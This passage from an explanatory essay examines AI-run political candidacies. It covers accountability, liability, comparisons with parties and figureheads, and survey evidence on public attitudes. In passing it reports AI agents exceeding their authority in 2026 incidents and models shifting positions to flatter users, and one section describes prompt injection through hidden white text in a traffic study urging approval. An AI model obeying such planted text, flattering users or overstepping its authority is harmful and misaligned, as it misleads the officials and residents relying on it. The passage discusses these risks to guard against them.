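They would also struggle to work out what to punish. Suppose a voter starts out thinking that a bad model, a bad prompt and a careless mayor are equally likely explanations for the loss. News of the missing $600,000 doesn't help her choose, because all three would produce it. Then an auditor reports that another model caught the mistake. If that result has a 90 per cent chance when the model was at fault, and a 30 per cent chance under either of the other explanations, her estimate that the model was at fault should become:

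0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.6

One test has taken her from 33 to 60 per cent, which is progress. But she can vote only for or against a person, so if she concludes that the prompt was to blame, she can't vote for a better one unless a candidate offers it.

She may also blame the mayor less than she would blame an ordinary one. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that laypeople spread responsibility across the humans and the AI involved. If voters did so here, an AI-run mayor would lose fewer votes for the same mistake and have less reason to be careful. Or they might be furious that he never read the contract. No AI-run candidate has won, so there are no election results to show how voters would react. The paper itself offers a proof that accountability is impossible for groups of humans and AI agents under certain formal conditions, but a mayor with one chatbot is a much simpler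 case than the "collectives" in its title.

Recall elections, which many American cities allow, would let voters act sooner, but voters could still remove only the human officeholder. In Colombia, where mayors can be recalled for departing from their registered programme, a mayor whose programme was to obey an AI could have risked recall by overriding it and refusing to sign the contract, even though that would have saved the city $600,000.

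Where the law allows it, removing the officeholder for misconduct or neglect of duty could interrupt the system more effectively. A deputy or senior council member often takes over until the next election, and that person has probably not promised to follow the AI's instructions. The friend would lose the signature she depended on, though she could try again with a new candidate in the next campaign.

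### Prosecutions and lawsuits

The mayor is unlikely to go to prison over the street lights, because corruption offences usually require intent and a foolish contract is not normally a crime. If the lighting company had paid his friend to upload the old guide, she could face charges for fraud or bribery, while his ignorance might well protect him. Someone who wants to corrupt a mayor's decision normally has to bribe or deceive him, and a mayor who signs without reading is very easy to deceive.

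Some countries also punish carelessness with public money. In 2016 a French court convicted Christine Lagarde, a former finance minister, of negligence because she had not challenged an arbitration award that cost the state about €400 million. She said she had acted in good faith, and the court imposed no penalty. The offence requires that an official's negligence let somebody else misappropriate public money, so an honest mix-up over a grant would probably not qualify. The case of the bribed friend is a closer match, and a French mayor who had signed without reading might face prosecution for it.

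Suing the mayor for the $600,000 would be difficult in the United States. The law often protects officials from paying personally for decisions they make in good faith, partly because few people would take the job otherwise. In *Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998), the Supreme Court held that local legislators have absolute immunity from federal civil rights suits over their legislative acts, and that a mayor had the same immunity for signing an ordinance. Buying street lights is closer to an administrative act, for which the protection is weaker and varies by state.

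Much of that weaker protection covers "discretionary" decisions, which require an official to use judgement. A lawyer for the city could argue that a mayor who had publicly given up his judgement shouldn't benefit from a rule meant to protect it. No court appears to have considered this argument, but if one accepted it, figurehead mayors would have a strong reason to phone the state.

Liability would at least get some of the money back, but it wouldn't correct the guide or explain the advice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new legal rules alone will close the gap. A city might do better to require the operator to be an employee or an insured contractor. The council could then question the person who knew which guide the system had used, and an insurer that might have to pay for the next mistake would want to see the records.

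## How does following an AI differ from following a party, a patron or an online vote?

The mayor who bought the street lights relied on judgment other than his own, as do many politicians who don't use chatbots. Legislators vote on far more measures than they can study. Most vote as their party asks, rely on staff to tell them what a bill does, and pay attention to donors and polls. In the British House of Commons, party managers called whips tell MPs each week which votes matter and how to cast them, and most MPs comply in well over 90% of votes.

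A defender of AI-run candidacies can therefore argue that Miller only wanted to swap one source of instructions for another, and that he was more honest about it than most politicians. Anyone in Cheyenne could find out that VIC would decide, while voters rarely learn what donors tell senators in private.

The complaint about parties predates chatbots. The Swedish philosophy teacher Per Norbäck helped found a party whose councillor took instructions from residents online. In *Kritik av valdemokratin* ("A critique of electoral democracy"), he argues that when parties form two blocs, nearly half of the elected members have no influence and the rest must follow whatever their leaders agree. He also asks why people can change their bank or electricity supplier whenever they like but can't change their political representative between elections.

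### Is it enough to be open about it?

Murray Hill Inc., a small public relations firm in Maryland, took this kind of openness to its limit as a joke. In January 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government may not limit what corporations spend independently on elections. Murray Hill responded by announcing its own run for Congress, with a "designated human" to do the tasks that required a physical person. Election officials refused to register the company as a voter, and it never got onto the ballot.

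The designated human was as candid about his role as Miller was about being a "meat avatar". Candour alone doesn't settle whether such an arrangement is acceptable. Most people would object to a candidate who openly promised to vote as a named company told him to, because the company would be using a public vote for its own profit.

VIC has an advantage over Murray Hill because it has no profits to protect, although the company that trains the underlying model does. The disclosure was also limited. Voters knew the chatbot's name, but they couldn't know which documents Miller would give it or how he would word the questions.

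### Residents who instruct a councillor online

Norbäck's party, Demoex, held one seat on the council of Vallentuna, a Stockholm suburb of about 30,000 people, from 2002 to 2014. It is the longest trial of a promise like Endacott's. The idea came from a school event in October 2000 where students debated local politicians, first online and then face to face. According to Nollen's *Demoex* (2010), the students liked the speed and structure of the online debate but felt that the politicians dominated the spoken one. The party's first campaign cost about $2,000, and 1.7 per cent of the vote was enough for a seat.

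Demoex used this procedure:

1. Members rated each item on the council's agenda from 1 to 5.
2. Items with an average above 3 went to an online debate, which anyone could join, and then to a vote. Any resident over 16 could register to vote.
3. Voting closed the day before the council met.
4. The councillor, who had signed a contract to follow the result, voted accordingly.

With five seats and 60 per cent support for a proposal, the party would have cast three votes in favour. It only ever had one seat, so it couldn't split its vote.

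newDemocracy's *Demoex Sweden* (2013) describes a councillor who voted with the members on every issue, but neither it nor Nollen gives a tally. The results in the council are clearer. Over four years members developed more than 80 proposals and took 33 of them to the council, which approved six with minor changes. A party with one of 41 seats needs at least 20 other people to agree with it before it can pass anything, so six is a respectable number.

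Demoex at first let members hand their votes to somebody they trusted. According to Direktdemokraterna's *History*, it stopped mainly because delegation in small groups concentrated power. If forty members take part and fifteen of them give their votes to another participant, that person casts sixteen votes and needs only five more for a majority. The other reason was that the company behind the voting software went bankrupt in 2004 and the party had to find a new system. Dependence on a supplier was therefore a problem for this sort of politics long before OpenAI closed Miller's account.

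The party won 2.9 per cent in 2006 and 1.76 per cent in 2010. It then merged with two similar parties to form a national party, Direktdemokraterna, and lost the seat in 2014. Its first councillor, Parisa Liljestrand, was a 19-year-old student when elected. She later joined the centre-right Moderates, led Vallentuna's executive from 2015 to 2022 and became Sweden's culture minister in October 2022, as the Riksdag's *Parisa Liljestrand (Mod)* records. Her own politics hardly mattered to Demoex's voters as long as she kept to the contract.

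The Net Party made a similar offer in Buenos Aires in 2013. According to This Big City's *Digital Revolutions*, its legislators would follow the majority on an app, bring the most relevant comments into the debate, and abstain if the system went down or was hacked. Deciding this in advance was sensible, but it meant that anyone who could crash the app could make the legislators abstain. Miller planned to switch to another model if he lost his software, which might have led to different votes.

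The Net Party never got to test its rule because it won about 22,000 votes, less than half of the 3 per cent it needed for a seat, Americas Quarterly reported. The city legislature did pilot the party's software for 35 days in late 2014, according to Participedia. Americas Quarterly describes a minority party's bill on nurses' working conditions that passed after users cast 6,000 votes for it. Legislators were free to ignore those votes, so we can't tell how much difference they made.

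The Australian party Flux ran with no policies. Members would instruct the party's senator by voting yes or no on each bill through an app, according to SBS's *Crowdsourcing democracy*. They could also give up their vote on one issue to have more say on another. Flux never won a seat in parliament. Its Canberra branch lost its registration in 2021 because it had fielded no candidates at two consecutive elections, according to Elections ACT's *Deregistration of The Flux Party* (2021). The national party lost its registration the following year, after the minimum membership rose from 500 to 1,500. Flux submitted a further list of 4,680 people whom it considered members, but the Australian Electoral Commission's *Statement of Reasons* concluded that it had fewer than 1,500 members.

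### What happened when such a party reached government

Italy's Five Star Movement is the only one of these parties to have governed a country. It won almost a third of the vote in 2018 and became the largest party in parliament. From 2016 its members used a platform called Rousseau to choose candidates, comment on draft laws and vote on major decisions. Davide Casaleggio, the son of one of the party's founders, managed the platform. The Local's *The Five Star voting platform that could thwart Italy’s coalition deal* reports that the database recorded how each person had voted, and that in 2017 a student broke in several times and published members' details.

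The online votes did sometimes constrain the party's leaders. In January 2014, on an earlier system, members voted to stop treating illegal immigration as a crime. The founders, Beppe Grillo and Gianroberto Casaleggio, had publicly attacked two of their senators for proposing this, but the party's senators followed the members' vote.

More often the leaders chose the subject, the timing and the wording. In February 2019 a court wanted to try Matteo Salvini, the interior minister and Five Star's coalition partner, for keeping migrants on board a coastguard ship. The Senate had to give permission, so Five Star asked its members. A "yes" on the ballot meant no trial, and Grillo himself made fun of the wording. About 52,000 people voted, 59 per cent of them to block the trial, and most Five Star senators voted the same way. A chatbot's operator has the same power over the question, but the Five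 Star members who voted could at least see that the wording was strange.

The party's parliamentarians also did not always obey its members' votes. When members voted in 2021 to join Mario Draghi's government, some parliamentarians refused to support it, and the party expelled more than thirty of them. Fewer people were taking part in the detailed work, and comments on draft laws had been falling since 2014 even though the number of registered users was rising.

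Rousseau stopped serving the party in April 2021, after a dispute over money and over who controlled the members' data. The party had governed Italy, but it could not contact its own members because someone else ran the software. For months it was unable to hold the online vote to confirm the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte as its new leader.

### Lurleen Wallace and her husband

Human figureheads resemble Miller's plan more closely, because their instructions come from one source rather than a crowd. In 1966 Alabama's constitution barred its segregationist governor, George Wallace, from serving two terms in a row. The state senate refused to change the rule, so his wife Lurleen ran instead and told voters he would stay on as her adviser. She beat nine other candidates in the Democratic primary without a runoff and won the general election easily.

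Alabama's voters elected a declared figurehead for George Wallace, but they knew how he governed. He had just run the state for four years and was still giving speeches and talking to reporters. Voters in Cheyenne had no record in government by which to judge VIC.

Lurleen Wallace did not follow her husband in everything. After visiting the state's overcrowded institutions for people with mental illness and learning disabilities, she pressed for more money for them. She died of cancer in May 1968, and the lieutenant governor, Albert Brewer, took over. George Wallace had no hold over Brewer, so he had to run against him in 1970 to get the office back, and he won. The adviser had to ask for votes in his own name, which VIC can't legally do.

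### Husbands who run India's village councils

Lurleen Wallace agreed to the arrangement, but many women in Indian village government have had little choice. A 1992 constitutional amendment reserved a third of council seats for women, who now hold about 46 per cent of them, according to Scroll's *Government panel seeks ‘exemplary penalties’ for husbands of women village chiefs*. In some villages a husband or another male relative does the woman's job. Indians call him a "sarpanch pati", or village council head's husband. Deccan Chronicle's *Panel asks states to act against sarpanch patis* reports that he may sign documents with her seal, give officials verbal orders and control the money.

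One of these women is Meena, a 65-year-old in the state of Maharashtra. Her husband, a career politician, wanted to lead the council, but the state reserved the seat for a woman. He encouraged her to run and then, in her words, began to "look after everything", according to Boston University's *Institutional Practices, Not Power-Hungry Husbands, Are the Biggest Problem Facing Female Leaders*.

It is hard to say how common this is. A *Study on Elected Women Representatives (EWR)* (2024), presented to a government committee, found the practice in every state it covered except Kerala. But Seminar's *Are husbands the problem?* reports that when researchers interviewed council heads in more than 360 villages in Maharashtra, 66 per cent of the women and 87 per cent of the men said they made the most council decisions in their household. Some of the women may have overstated their independence,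 but 13 per cent of the men didn't claim to be the main decision-maker either, so sex doesn't explain all of the 34 per cent of women who didn't. The researchers blame the way local government works more than they blame husbands.

In Gujarat, a 2025 survey found that women ran about 800 councils independently and their husbands influenced about 1,600, according to Gujarat Samachar's *The fall of the ‘sarpanch pati’*. The article puts the 800 at roughly 20 per cent of the total, which makes the 1,600 about 40 per cent. In 2018, the same organisation had found that nearly 40 per cent of women council heads were figureheads, so these figures suggest little decline in husbands' influence, although the article treats the 2025 results as progress.

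Technology has made the practice easier. In interviews reported in BIGD's *She won the election but who holds the phone*, every male council head owned a phone and used it for official work, but only 44 per cent of the women owned one and 26 per cent used it for their duties. A husband who answers his wife's official messages can act in her place without attending the meeting. An office-holder who never opens the chatbot herself would depend in much the same way on whoever operates it for her.

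The committee's report, the Ministry of Panchayati Raj's *Transforming Women's Representation and Role in Panchayati Raj Institutions* (2025), recommends ways to eliminate the practice. According to Scroll, its proposals include "exemplary penalties" for the men, helplines, watchdog committees and public swearing-in ceremonies for the women. The national government accepted the proposals, but a minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, indicates that acting on them is up to the states.

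These remedies depend on the elected woman being willing to do the job if her relatives let her. They wouldn't help with Landon Miller, who volunteered to be a figurehead and said he didn't care about politics. He wasn't keeping a reserved seat from its proper holder, and he had told everyone about the arrangement in advance. An AI-run candidacy is therefore much better on consent and openness than a husband governing in his wife's place.

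### Naming, questioning, bargaining and removal

Other things also matter to people who have to live with the decisions. The table compares who really decides in each arrangement and what others can do about it.

| Who decides | Can people name them? | Can people question them? | Can colleagues bargain with them? | Can anyone remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Yes | Yes, in parliament and the press | Yes | Yes, voters or their own members |
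| George Wallace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by ending Lurleen's term, until he ran again |
| A council head's husband | Usually, in a village | Informally | Yes | Only by removing his wife |
| Demoex's members | As a group | In the online debate | Only by persuading enough of them before the vote | No, but they could change their minds |
| VIC | By name, but not by version | Yes, but its reasons may not be the real ones | Only through the operator | The operator or provider can replace it |

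VIC would have been fairly easy to question, since residents could have asked it about a vote at any hour, unlike a party leader. But as with the street lights, its answer might have had little to do with what produced the vote.

The arrangements differ most in bargaining. In the summer of 2025, more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment to stop their own government's welfare bill. On the day of the vote, ministers dropped the planned cuts to Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Most of those MPs follow the party whip almost all the time, and they could get a concession because the government needed their votes and didn't want to lose them again the following week.

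A small example shows why this would be difficult for an office-holder who follows an AI. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay each represent one ward on a three-member council. Dana's ward wants a playground and Eli's wants a library. Each project is worth 5 to the ward that gets it and leaves each of the other two wards worse off by 1. If all three members vote for their own ward's interest, both projects lose two to one. If Dana and Eli agree to support both, their wards gain 4 each and Fay's loses 2, so the city is better off by 6.

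Now suppose that Eli has promised to obey a chatbot, and that the library comes up for a vote this month and the playground next month. Dana will support the library if Eli promises to support the playground. He can't promise, because he doesn't know what the chatbot will recommend next month. If the operator asks it about the playground alone, it may well recommend voting no. Without Eli's promise, Dana doesn't support the library, so it fails and both wards lose out.

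A supporter might welcome the deal's collapse. Fay's residents would be glad of it, and politicians use the same kind of deal to pass plenty of projects that cost more than they are worth. The operator could also describe the deal to the chatbot and ask about both projects together, but somebody would still have to negotiate with Dana beforehand and guarantee the second vote afterwards. That person would be doing the politician's job without having been elected. Demoex's councillor had a milder version of this problem, since her members decided the day before each meeting.

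Following a party also differs because its members can remove the person who instructs them. Boris Johnson announced his resignation as Conservative leader in July 2022 after dozens of his ministers and aides had quit. Landon Miller could have stopped using VIC at any time, but doing so would have broken his central campaign promise.

Unlike a party, a chatbot can't punish a politician who disobeys it. In July 2024 Labour suspended seven MPs who had voted against the government over a limit on child benefits. A councillor who overrode her AI would have to explain herself to voters, but the AI couldn't suspend her, so in that respect she would be freer than most backbenchers.

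### A promise, or a settled outlook?

In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguished several kinds of representation, two of which help clarify what voters would be choosing. In promissory representation, candidates say what they will do and voters later judge whether they did it. In gyroscopic representation, voters choose somebody whose principles and character they like and leave that person to act on them, relying on a good choice rather than the threat of removal. The term refers to the way a gyroscope keeps its direction when the thing around it turns.

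Endacott's offer was promissory, since he said he would vote as the validators scored. Miller's was partly promissory and partly gyroscopic. He promised to obey VIC, and anyone could check this by comparing VIC's answers with his votes. But knowing that he would obey perfectly would not tell a voter what he would do about parks or policing. She would have to know VIC's outlook, as voters must when they choose a gyroscopic representative.

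In one way, a voter can get to know a chatbot better than a human candidate. She could spend an evening asking it two hundred questions, on everything from snow ploughs to police pay, which is more than any human candidate would answer. Its instructions to be sceptical of lofty proposals and to avoid being "wishy-washy" also give it a kind of character, which she could like or dislike.

VIC's answers may depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models moved a long way towards Republican positions when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. If a conservative and a progressive each spent an evening with VIC and mentioned their politics, both might be convinced that it shared their outlook. At most one of them would be right about how it would vote, because Miller would be the one asking it the council's question. Human candidates flatter voters too, but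 they have to do it in public, where the other side can hear.

The AI also has to stay the same after the election. A candidate could partly ensure this by running a fixed model on his own computer and publishing the system prompt. Miller instead switched from one version of VIC to the next.

### How far the comparison with parties goes

A backbencher who reads nothing and votes as the whip says is no better informed than Landon Miller would have been, and both are legally free to refuse. Most voters know little about their local candidate but can guess from his party label how he will vote on taxes, and Miller wanted the name VIC to do something similar. If it is acceptable to elect a stranger because he will follow a party, it can't be wrong in itself to elect one because he will follow something else.

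But a party's members have a say in its line. They argue about it in meetings, help to write the manifesto and warn the leaders when their constituents are angry. In 2025, Labour rebels changed the line by refusing to support it. A party's label is also hard to change quietly, because thousands of people have built careers on it and would complain. By contrast, nobody in Cheyenne was in a position to object when Miller replaced VIC with VIC 2.0.

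The comparison would become closer and more worrying if many AI-run candidates won seats. One such member on a council like Vallentuna's would have one vote in 41, and the other 40 members could work around it. If 21 members relied on the same company's model, they would tend to vote together without having agreed to, and an update to that model could change the council's majority overnight.

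## What do voters think of handing political decisions to AI?

Electing 21 AI-run members to one council would take many willing voters, and a well-known survey suggests they exist. In January 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China. They asked how people would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving those seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour, according to IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021).

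Support was 75 per cent in China, 66 per cent in Spain and 59 per cent in Italy, but only 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain. More than 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the idea, while most people over 55 didn't. The sample averages about 250 people per country, so the gap between Spain and Britain is far too large to be chance, but the true European figure could easily be 49 per cent instead of the reported 51.

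The question also made the algorithm sound very good, though no single system could maximise everyone's interests, because those interests conflict. IE University announced in a headline that one in two Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots", but the algorithm would have taken only some of the seats.

Only 15 per cent of Europeans in the same survey would rather have a robot than a human drive their taxi home. Someone could reasonably want a machine in parliament but not driving her taxi if she thinks taxi drivers do their job well and politicians don't.

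Two years earlier, the same university had found half as much support. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) measured support for letting an AI make important decisions about running the country. Gudiño-Rosero gives the sample as 2,576 people in eight European countries. The question changed between 2019 and 2021, and opinion may have changed too, so we can't read the two figures as a trend.

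### The same budget, decided three ways

An experiment can separate people's views of AI from the effect of a question's wording better than a poll can. In April 2019, researchers gave 572 members of a German online panel a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, but the last paragraph varied. One group read that EU politicians decided the budget alone, another that an AI system decided it using all available data, and a third that the AI made suggestions, which politicians then passed.

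Participants found the AI less democratic than the politicians, as the researchers had expected. On a five-point scale, they rated it about half a point lower for giving citizens a say, although the politicians scored only 1.9. They also thought the AI's procedure was less fair and less likely to achieve the budget's goals (3.15 against 3.37), although the researchers had expected them to find the AI more effective. They were less willing to accept the AI's budget, even though it was identical to the politicians'.

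The mixed arrangement did much better. People thought it gave citizens less of a say than politicians deciding alone, but their ratings did not differ significantly on fairness, achieving the goals or accepting the result. The participants were unpaid volunteers, 59 per cent of whom had been through higher education, so their scores may not match those of the wider public. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

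Miller's plan is formally the mixed arrangement, but his promise never to override VIC would make it work much like the AI deciding alone. People who approve of a human having the final say may therefore not approve of his plan.

### How much weight should an AI have?

In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) asked people in Britain about this in three studies. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts, and to advise them rather than decide by itself. They accepted AI more readily when the decision was less ideologically charged.

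Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 study, apparently this one, in which more than 60 per cent of people would approve of a split that gave AI 25 per cent of the weight and politicians 75 per cent. How much power this gives the AI depends on how many politicians share the 75 per cent. A mayor who held all of it could always outvote the AI. On a council of nine, each member would have about 8.3 per cent, so the AI would have as much weight as three councillors. If the councillors voted five to four against a rezoning and the AI voted for it, the rezoning would pass by about 58 per cent to 42. Respondents who pictured the AI as an adviser might not expect it to be able to overturn a council majority.

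People surveyed in Britain and Japan preferred AI that helps politicians to AI that replaces them. For *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. They asked separately about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions and about AI or robots that make decisions instead of politicians. Eighty per cent of the British respondents opposed replacing politicians, according to Brunel University of London's *As the UK government expands its use of AI* (2025), while people in Japan were slightly more open to it.

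In *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), the same team found a similar pattern for officials. People in both countries were relatively open to AI handling routine administration, but less open to it making decisions that were complex or needed discretion. A mayor who followed an AI's instructions would hand it both kinds of decision, from approving a parking permit to dismissing a police chief.

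Voters may also care who supplies the AI. Pickering and colleagues describe a British experiment, published by Horvath and others in 2023, in which people were more willing to accept AI in public services if it was accurate and transparent and they could appeal against its decisions. They were much less willing if private companies were involved. VIC ran on a private company's model, and Miller offered no way to appeal against its decisions.

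### Few people want an AI to decide for them

The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues series. It reports that 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding for them. Even if all of them were among the 36.6 per cent, about nine in ten of that larger group did not choose this option.

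Letting a human representative decide was also unpopular, with only 8.4 per cent of respondents choosing it. The most popular choice, at 49.7 per cent, was an AI that helped people understand the issues and left the decision to them. That is closer to what Endacott and Redondo promised than to what Miller did. But only 26.6 per cent were comfortable with an AI representing their arguments, and only 9.5 per cent with one attending a meeting in their place, so the result isn't an endorsement of Endacott's and Redondo's systems.

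Even when considering a case in which AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent of participants said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. In every demographic group, at least 45 per cent agreed that humans should make the decision because they are the ones affected. This is a serious problem for Miller's argument that a better-informed system should take over, because these people would object even if the system were better informed.

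The survey participants came from an online recruitment service, and 67 per cent were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that 58 per cent thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives, but *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that nearly 38 per cent said this about government representatives in the fourth round. The difference may be because people think less of their local politicians, but without the exact wording and survey round for the 58 per cent figure, the lower figure is safer to use.

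Support for AI in politics can also shrink when a question concerns people's own behaviour. In 2021, 44 per cent of Dutch respondents told IE University that they favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that, of more than 1,000 Dutch citizens surveyed that year, 77 per cent said they were unlikely to ask an AI tool for advice about candidates, parties or election issues, and only one in ten said they were likely to. Asking for advice commits a voter to much less than giving away a seat does. The surveys are four years apart and some people may not admit to using a chatbot this way, but the gap is still hard to explain if the 44 per cent meant their answer literally. People can easily tell a pollster that an algorithm should sit in parliament, because nobody expects it to happen.

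### Trust in AI, or distrust of politicians?

A poll question about replacing politicians with AI measures how respondents rate AI compared with politicians. Someone who rates politicians 2 out of 10 and AI 4 might well support replacing some politicians, even though she thinks AI would be bad at the job. Someone who rates politicians 8 and AI 7 would say no, although he thinks much more highly of AI than she does. A pollster who sees only a yes or a no can't tell whether it reflects the respondent's opinion of politicians or of AI.

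IE University's researchers thought low opinions of politicians explained much of the support. In 2019 Diego Rubio said the support probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians, TechCentral reported. Two years later his colleague Oscar Jonsson pointed to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Europeans in their survey ranked ending corruption as the most important step towards improving their belief in democracy, which is some evidence for the researchers' explanation.

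In Britain and Japan, Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted their government more tended to be more accepting of AI in parliament. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust were the main cause of support for AI. König (2023) found in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that people in Germany were sceptical overall about using AI in politics. According to Pickering and colleagues' summary of his work, the sceptics included people with populist views, who tend to think badly of political elites.

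This makes sense if people expect the government to control the AI. The investigation into the agency behind Diella suggests that a voter who thinks ministers are corrupt has little reason to trust software those ministers bought. Distrust of politicians may therefore lead people to want an alternative but also to distrust an AI that politicians provide. Miller offered an AI from outside the government, so distrustful voters might have liked it more than the AIs in these surveys, but nobody seems to have tested this.

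### What the votes can tell us

AI candidates have done far worse than the surveys might lead us to expect. Miller won about 3 per cent of the vote in Cheyenne, Gaitana won less than 2 per cent for the seat it sought, and Andrew Gray won 99 votes in England. According to Gudiño-Rosero, the "AI mayor" candidate in Tama won 4,013 votes in 2018 and only 516 in 2022.

Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the evidence so far suggests people who would give AI a chance in theory don't do so in practice. But his examples include SAM, Alisa and Ion, which apparently never appeared on a ballot, so their lack of electoral success isn't evidence of what voters think. The candidates who did stand are better but still weak evidence. Most were little known and had no established party behind them, and some were plainly seeking publicity. A voter could like the idea of an AI representative and still not want that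 particular person to hold the office.

A rough calculation shows how little we can infer from Miller's result. Suppose 40 per cent of Cheyenne's voters liked the idea of AI in government, the same as the American figure in IE University's survey. Suppose also that half of them knew that "Victor Miller" on the ballot meant VIC, and that 15 per cent of those cared about it more than anything else in the race. His share would be:

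0.40 × 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.03

Now suppose that only 6 per cent liked the idea, but all of them knew about VIC and half cared about it most:

0.06 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.03

Both sets of made-up numbers give Miller's 3 per cent, so his result is compatible with either a lot of support for AI in government or very little. It does limit how many people could have felt strongly in favour, because if a third of Cheyenne had badly wanted an AI mayor, more of them would probably have found out that Miller was offering one.

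A small share of the vote can be enough to win a seat under some voting systems, as Demoex showed in Vallentuna. An AI-run candidate as popular as Miller might therefore get onto a council elected that way, even if 97 per cent of voters preferred somebody else.

### Answers from before 2026

Many of these answers are already old. IE University's respondents in 2021 had never used ChatGPT, so most of them were judging a technology they had to imagine. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports a more recent series of American surveys, which asked only whether people supported the development of AI. Average support stayed above the midpoint of the scale in all 82 weeks. But people can support building AI without wanting it to govern them, and the series also predates the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their authority.

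Those incidents may have reduced support for AI-run government. Brunel University of London reports that fear of AI was the strongest predictor of opposition to its use in politics, and the incidents gave people another reason to be afraid. But Pickering and colleagues found more support among people who felt able to use AI and saw it as beneficial, and many more people have now used a chatbot than in 2021. We can't tell from the older surveys which effect is larger. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* says that survey results on AI depend heavily on timing, sampling and how questions are framed.

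Repeating the 2021 question would help show whether opinion has changed, but that question was about giving an algorithm its own seats, which the law does not allow. A more useful survey would describe the same council candidate to everyone, telling one group that she would consult an AI before each vote, another that she would always obey it, and a third nothing about AI. The difference between the first two groups would show how much voters care whether she is free to reject the AI's advice.

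## What can voters and fellow legislators reasonably expect?

A candidate who promises to obey an AI asks voters to judge the software instead of the person. The people behind VIC, AI Steve and Diella have made four main claims: their systems read everything, can't be bribed, are consistent and are always available. Voters can test each claim to some extent, both before and after the election.

### Does it read everything?

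This claim is much stronger than it was in 2024. Language models process text as word fragments, about four for every three English words. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released shortly before Miller filed to run for mayor, could take in 128,000 fragments at once, or about 190 pages at 500 words a page. Several companies now sell models that can take in a million, or about 1,500 pages. The papers for a whole council meeting would usually fit within that limit, and few councillors read all of them.

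A model can take in a page without using it properly, though. Before the election, a voter could ask the candidate's AI ten questions about a long public report that she knows well. Some answers should be in footnotes, one should need figures from two chapters, and one shouldn't be in the report, to see whether the AI makes something up.

Ten correct answers would be encouraging but not conclusive. An AI that gets 26 per cent of such questions wrong has about a 5 per cent chance (0.74¹⁰) of answering all ten correctly. Ruling out an error rate above 3 per cent with the same confidence would take about a hundred correct answers in a row.

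Parliaments have been trying out similar uses. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026) describes a House of Lords trial in which AI summarised written evidence submitted to committees. Davies, a senior official in the House of Commons, thinks the trial showed potential but gives no error rate. In a survey of European Union parliaments for the *45th Bi-annual Report* of COSAC, a conference of their European affairs committees, 24 of 33 respondents said AI had saved time on drafting or research, and 26 named accuracy or reliability as one of the main challenges.

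Models' improvement on policy questions is harder to measure because these questions often have no agreed answer. A voter can check a model's facts and arithmetic, but not whether it was right to prefer a library to a playground.

After the election, she could compare the council's published agenda with a list of the documents the AI received. The list would have gaps even if the office-holder were honest, because some papers are confidential.

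### Can anyone bribe it?

People who want to influence a chatbot can't bribe it, but they can hide instructions in the documents it reads. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a model receives its instructions and documents as one long text. A developer's consultant could add a line in white letters to the margin of a traffic study, telling any AI that reads the study to recommend approval. The councillor wouldn't see the line, but her chatbot would receive it with the rest of the study.

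Officials from 23 parliaments discussed this risk in Rome in May 2026, at a meeting of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments. The meeting summary, *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), lists it as a particular danger for AI agents, which carry out several steps without waiting for a human. AI companies train their models to ignore hidden instructions, but they can't guarantee that this always works. An operator can remove white text by printing the study and scanning the printout, since white letters don't show up on white paper, but that wouldn't help against a misleading claim in ordinary black text.

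People can still bribe the operator, the person who runs the councillor's chatbot. Before the election, voters could ask who the operator is, who pays her and what property or shares she owns. Many councils make their members declare such interests, but a private person who operates a chatbot may not have to. After a suspicious vote, anyone with the same model and documents could rerun the question without the winning company's paper to see whether the answer changes.

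### Is it consistent?

Miller told VIC never to change its votes, but voters should want an AI that changes its answer for good reasons and keeps it otherwise. A voter can test for this by asking pairs of questions that differ in one detail. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as a bidder's name, should leave the answer the same, while a large enough price increase should turn a yes into a no. This test wouldn't work properly on a human candidate, who would remember the first question.

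The better models do fairly well on the first half of the test. The closed models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested rarely switched sides when only the loaded terms in a question changed. But software can go wrong in ways that a voter wouldn't think to test for. When the UK Parliament first tried using Microsoft's Copilot to help its contact centre staff, Copilot began answering in French, which Davies calls inexplicable.

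After the election, a voter could rerun the questions behind actual legislative votes, but only if the provider still offered the exact model version.

### Is it always available?

A voter can easily confirm that a chatbot answers at any hour, which makes it easier to reach than a politician. It is harder for her to find out whether her message will affect a vote. She could send a comment on a particular agenda item before the council meets, then check whether it is among the documents the AI received.

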